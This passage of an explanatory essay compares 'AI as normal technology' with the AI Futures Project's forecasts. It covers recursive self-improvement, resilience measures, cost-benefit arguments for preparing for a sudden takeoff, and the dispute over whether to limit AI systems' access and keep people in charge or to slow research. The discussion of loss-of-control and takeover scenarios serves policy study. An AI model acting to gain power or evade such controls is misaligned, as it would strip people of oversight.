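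Kapoor and colleagues criticize both AI executives who expect superintelligence to overcome every obstacle and people who treat existing institutions as fixed and try to make AI fit them. If AI designed promising drugs much faster than chemists do, for example, an enthusiast might expect cures for nearly all diseases, while a sceptic might answer that clinical trials would still take years. They agree with the sceptic about the delay, but want to know whether computer simulations or different rules could make drug testing faster. This is in tension with their forecast of slow change, since removing bottlenecks would weaken the reasons to expect it.

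They also take recursive self-improvement seriously enough to plan regular tests of it. Kapoor helped run the trial in which human researchers rejected both papers that AI agents had written, and the team plans to repeat such trials with newer models. Kapoor and colleagues see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. If that gap closed, they would lose one of their main reasons for doubting a runaway process.

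Kapoor and Narayanan mainly recommend resilience, which they call the most neglected defence. It means preparing society to withstand harm from any source, instead of relying on AI companies to prevent it. In their essay on government intervention, they propose using AI to test the defences of hospitals and power grids, paying experts who report security flaws, screening orders for synthetic biology, and tracking access to dangerous materials. These measures protect the links in Jones's chain that an attacker would try to break.

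Resilience is hard to achieve because many agencies, firms and local governments have to act, and legislators have to fund it. A president can restrict a few AI companies with far less effort. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has a poor record on this kind of work. Their preferred defence therefore depends on institutions that they say take decades to adjust to a new technology.

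### What responsible scepticism requires

Williams calls his own position "responsible AI scepticism". Responsible sceptics accept that AI is improving rapidly and acknowledge what it can already do. They don't confidently predict that progress is about to stop, or assume that human abilities have some mysterious basis that no machine could reproduce. Williams counts Narayanan among them, but Newport, who calls superintelligence a fairy tale, would probably not qualify.

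In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* (Smith, 2026), the economics writer Noah Smith reports that almost every discussion of AI safety he hears in San Francisco is about whether recursive self-improvement is near and whether to slow AI down to prevent an explosion. He increasingly doubts that this is the right discussion to have, but he isn't complacent about AI. Two months earlier, in *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* (Smith, 2026), he argued that sceptics needed to be "properly scared". He cited a survey of thousands of AI researchers whose median estimate of the chance that AI leads to human extinction, or something similarly bad, was 5 to 10 per cent.

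There is a good case for Smith's view of the debate. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas, whom he cites on the sceptical side, find that AI progress has accelerated even though each unit of it costs more. A laboratory could get the same dangerous hacking tool by spending ten times as much or by having its AI improve itself, and a hospital that lost its records to that tool would suffer the same harm whether or not r was above 1. But r does affect how long the hospital has to prepare, so the explosion debate matters more for deciding when to act than for deciding which harms to worry about.

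### The case for preparing anyway

No argument against a sudden takeoff is conclusive, so someone who thinks it unlikely might still prepare for it. Suppose a takeoff would do 1,000 units of damage and some measure would prevent a tenth of that. Suppose also that a superforecaster gives the takeoff a 2.5 per cent chance and an expert gives it 25 per cent, the probabilities their groups gave for explosive growth in the 2022 tournament. The measure is then worth 2.5 units to the superforecaster and 25 to the expert. Both should accept it if it costs one unit, but only the expert should if it costs ten. People who disagree strongly about the future can therefore agree on cheap precautions even if they disagree about expensive ones.

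Narayanan and Kapoor object to basing policy on calculations like these. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and poker players can calculate odds from the rules, but neither method works for an AI catastrophe, and personal estimates vary by orders of magnitude. A precaution might also make matters worse, so a calculation could be wrong about whether it helps as well as how much. They prefer policies that would help, or at least do no harm, whichever view of AI turns out to be right.

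That is a sensible test, but they don't apply it to everything they recommend. They want governments to promote competition, including through open models that anyone can download, though they acknowledge that this could make a superintelligence harder to control. They advise pursuing such policies cautiously and being ready to change course. That advice makes sense only if superintelligence is unlikely to arrive soon, so they too rely on a rough estimate of probability.

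The other argument for preparing now is that some measures will not work later. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list problems that very rapid progress could bring, including new weapons, extreme concentration of power, and disputes over resources in space. They accept that a well-behaved superintelligence could solve some of these problems, but argue that others would arise before it existed. They write on the website of their research group, Forethought, that companies and countries are more likely to agree to share power while nobody knows who will have it. Institutions that learn by slow trial and error would also need reform beforehand.

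This is a strong reply to Thorstad's suggestion of leaving the problem to later generations. Waiting is reasonable if there will be plenty of warning, but economic statistics might show an approaching takeoff only a year or two ahead. The argument doesn't justify every precaution, though. As Thorstad warns, safety methods designed for today's models might not work on their successors, but a law protecting whistleblowers would still be useful if the technology changed completely.

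### Where the two sides agree and conflict

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, is the best-known opponent of the normal-technology view. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, its members predict that within two to ten years AI will enter a loop of self-improvement, and that the resulting models will make most claims about AI's limits irrelevant. Even so, in November 2025 members of the two groups published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in the magazine Asterisk. The table combines the proposals in that article with the groups' other proposals. Alignment here means training AI to behave as people intend.

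| Measure | Narayanan and Kapoor | AI Futures Project |
|---|---|---|
| Safety reports, outside audits and whistleblower protection | For | For |
| More technical expertise in government | For | For |
| Letting current AI control critical systems | Against | Against |
| Wider use of AI in the economy | For | For |
| Alignment research | For, as one defence among several | For, as essential once AI matches the best humans |
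| Slowing frontier research | Against making it the main defence | For, to delay superintelligence until 2040 |

Both groups also think that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous, and they want people outside the laboratories to learn quickly about AI progress. They agreed that AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029, but the mathematical proofs of 2026 already make that forecast look too cautious.

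The conflict over slowing AI comes from a disagreement about how to prevent a loss of control. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that AI will keep getting more capable, and they want to stop capable systems from gaining power by limiting what they can access and keeping people in charge. The AI Futures Project expects such controls to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman, so it wants a delay to allow time to solve alignment first. Under the group's 2026 plan, as described by Rodriguez and Cox, the United States and China would make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions and spend a cautious decade on alignment.

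Kapoor and Narayanan think that restricting powerful AI to a few hands would be harmful and hard to enforce. If many businesses relied on one model, a single flaw could expose them all, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. Inspectors can enforce limits on nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, but the methods for building AI are widely known and open models are only months behind the best. Governments might therefore need ever more intrusive powers over research and publishing.

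The objection about concentrated power applies less to the 2040 plan than one might expect, because the AI Futures Project wants to spread power across more companies and countries while it slows research, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The objection about enforcement also applies more to some restrictions than to others. Open models show how hard it is to stop other developers from catching up with the leading laboratories. But a deal to stop those laboratories from racing further ahead might be enforceable for a time, because it would cover only a few companies, which depend on advanced chips that almost all come from one manufacturer. Better algorithms would steadily reduce the number of chips needed to break the deal.
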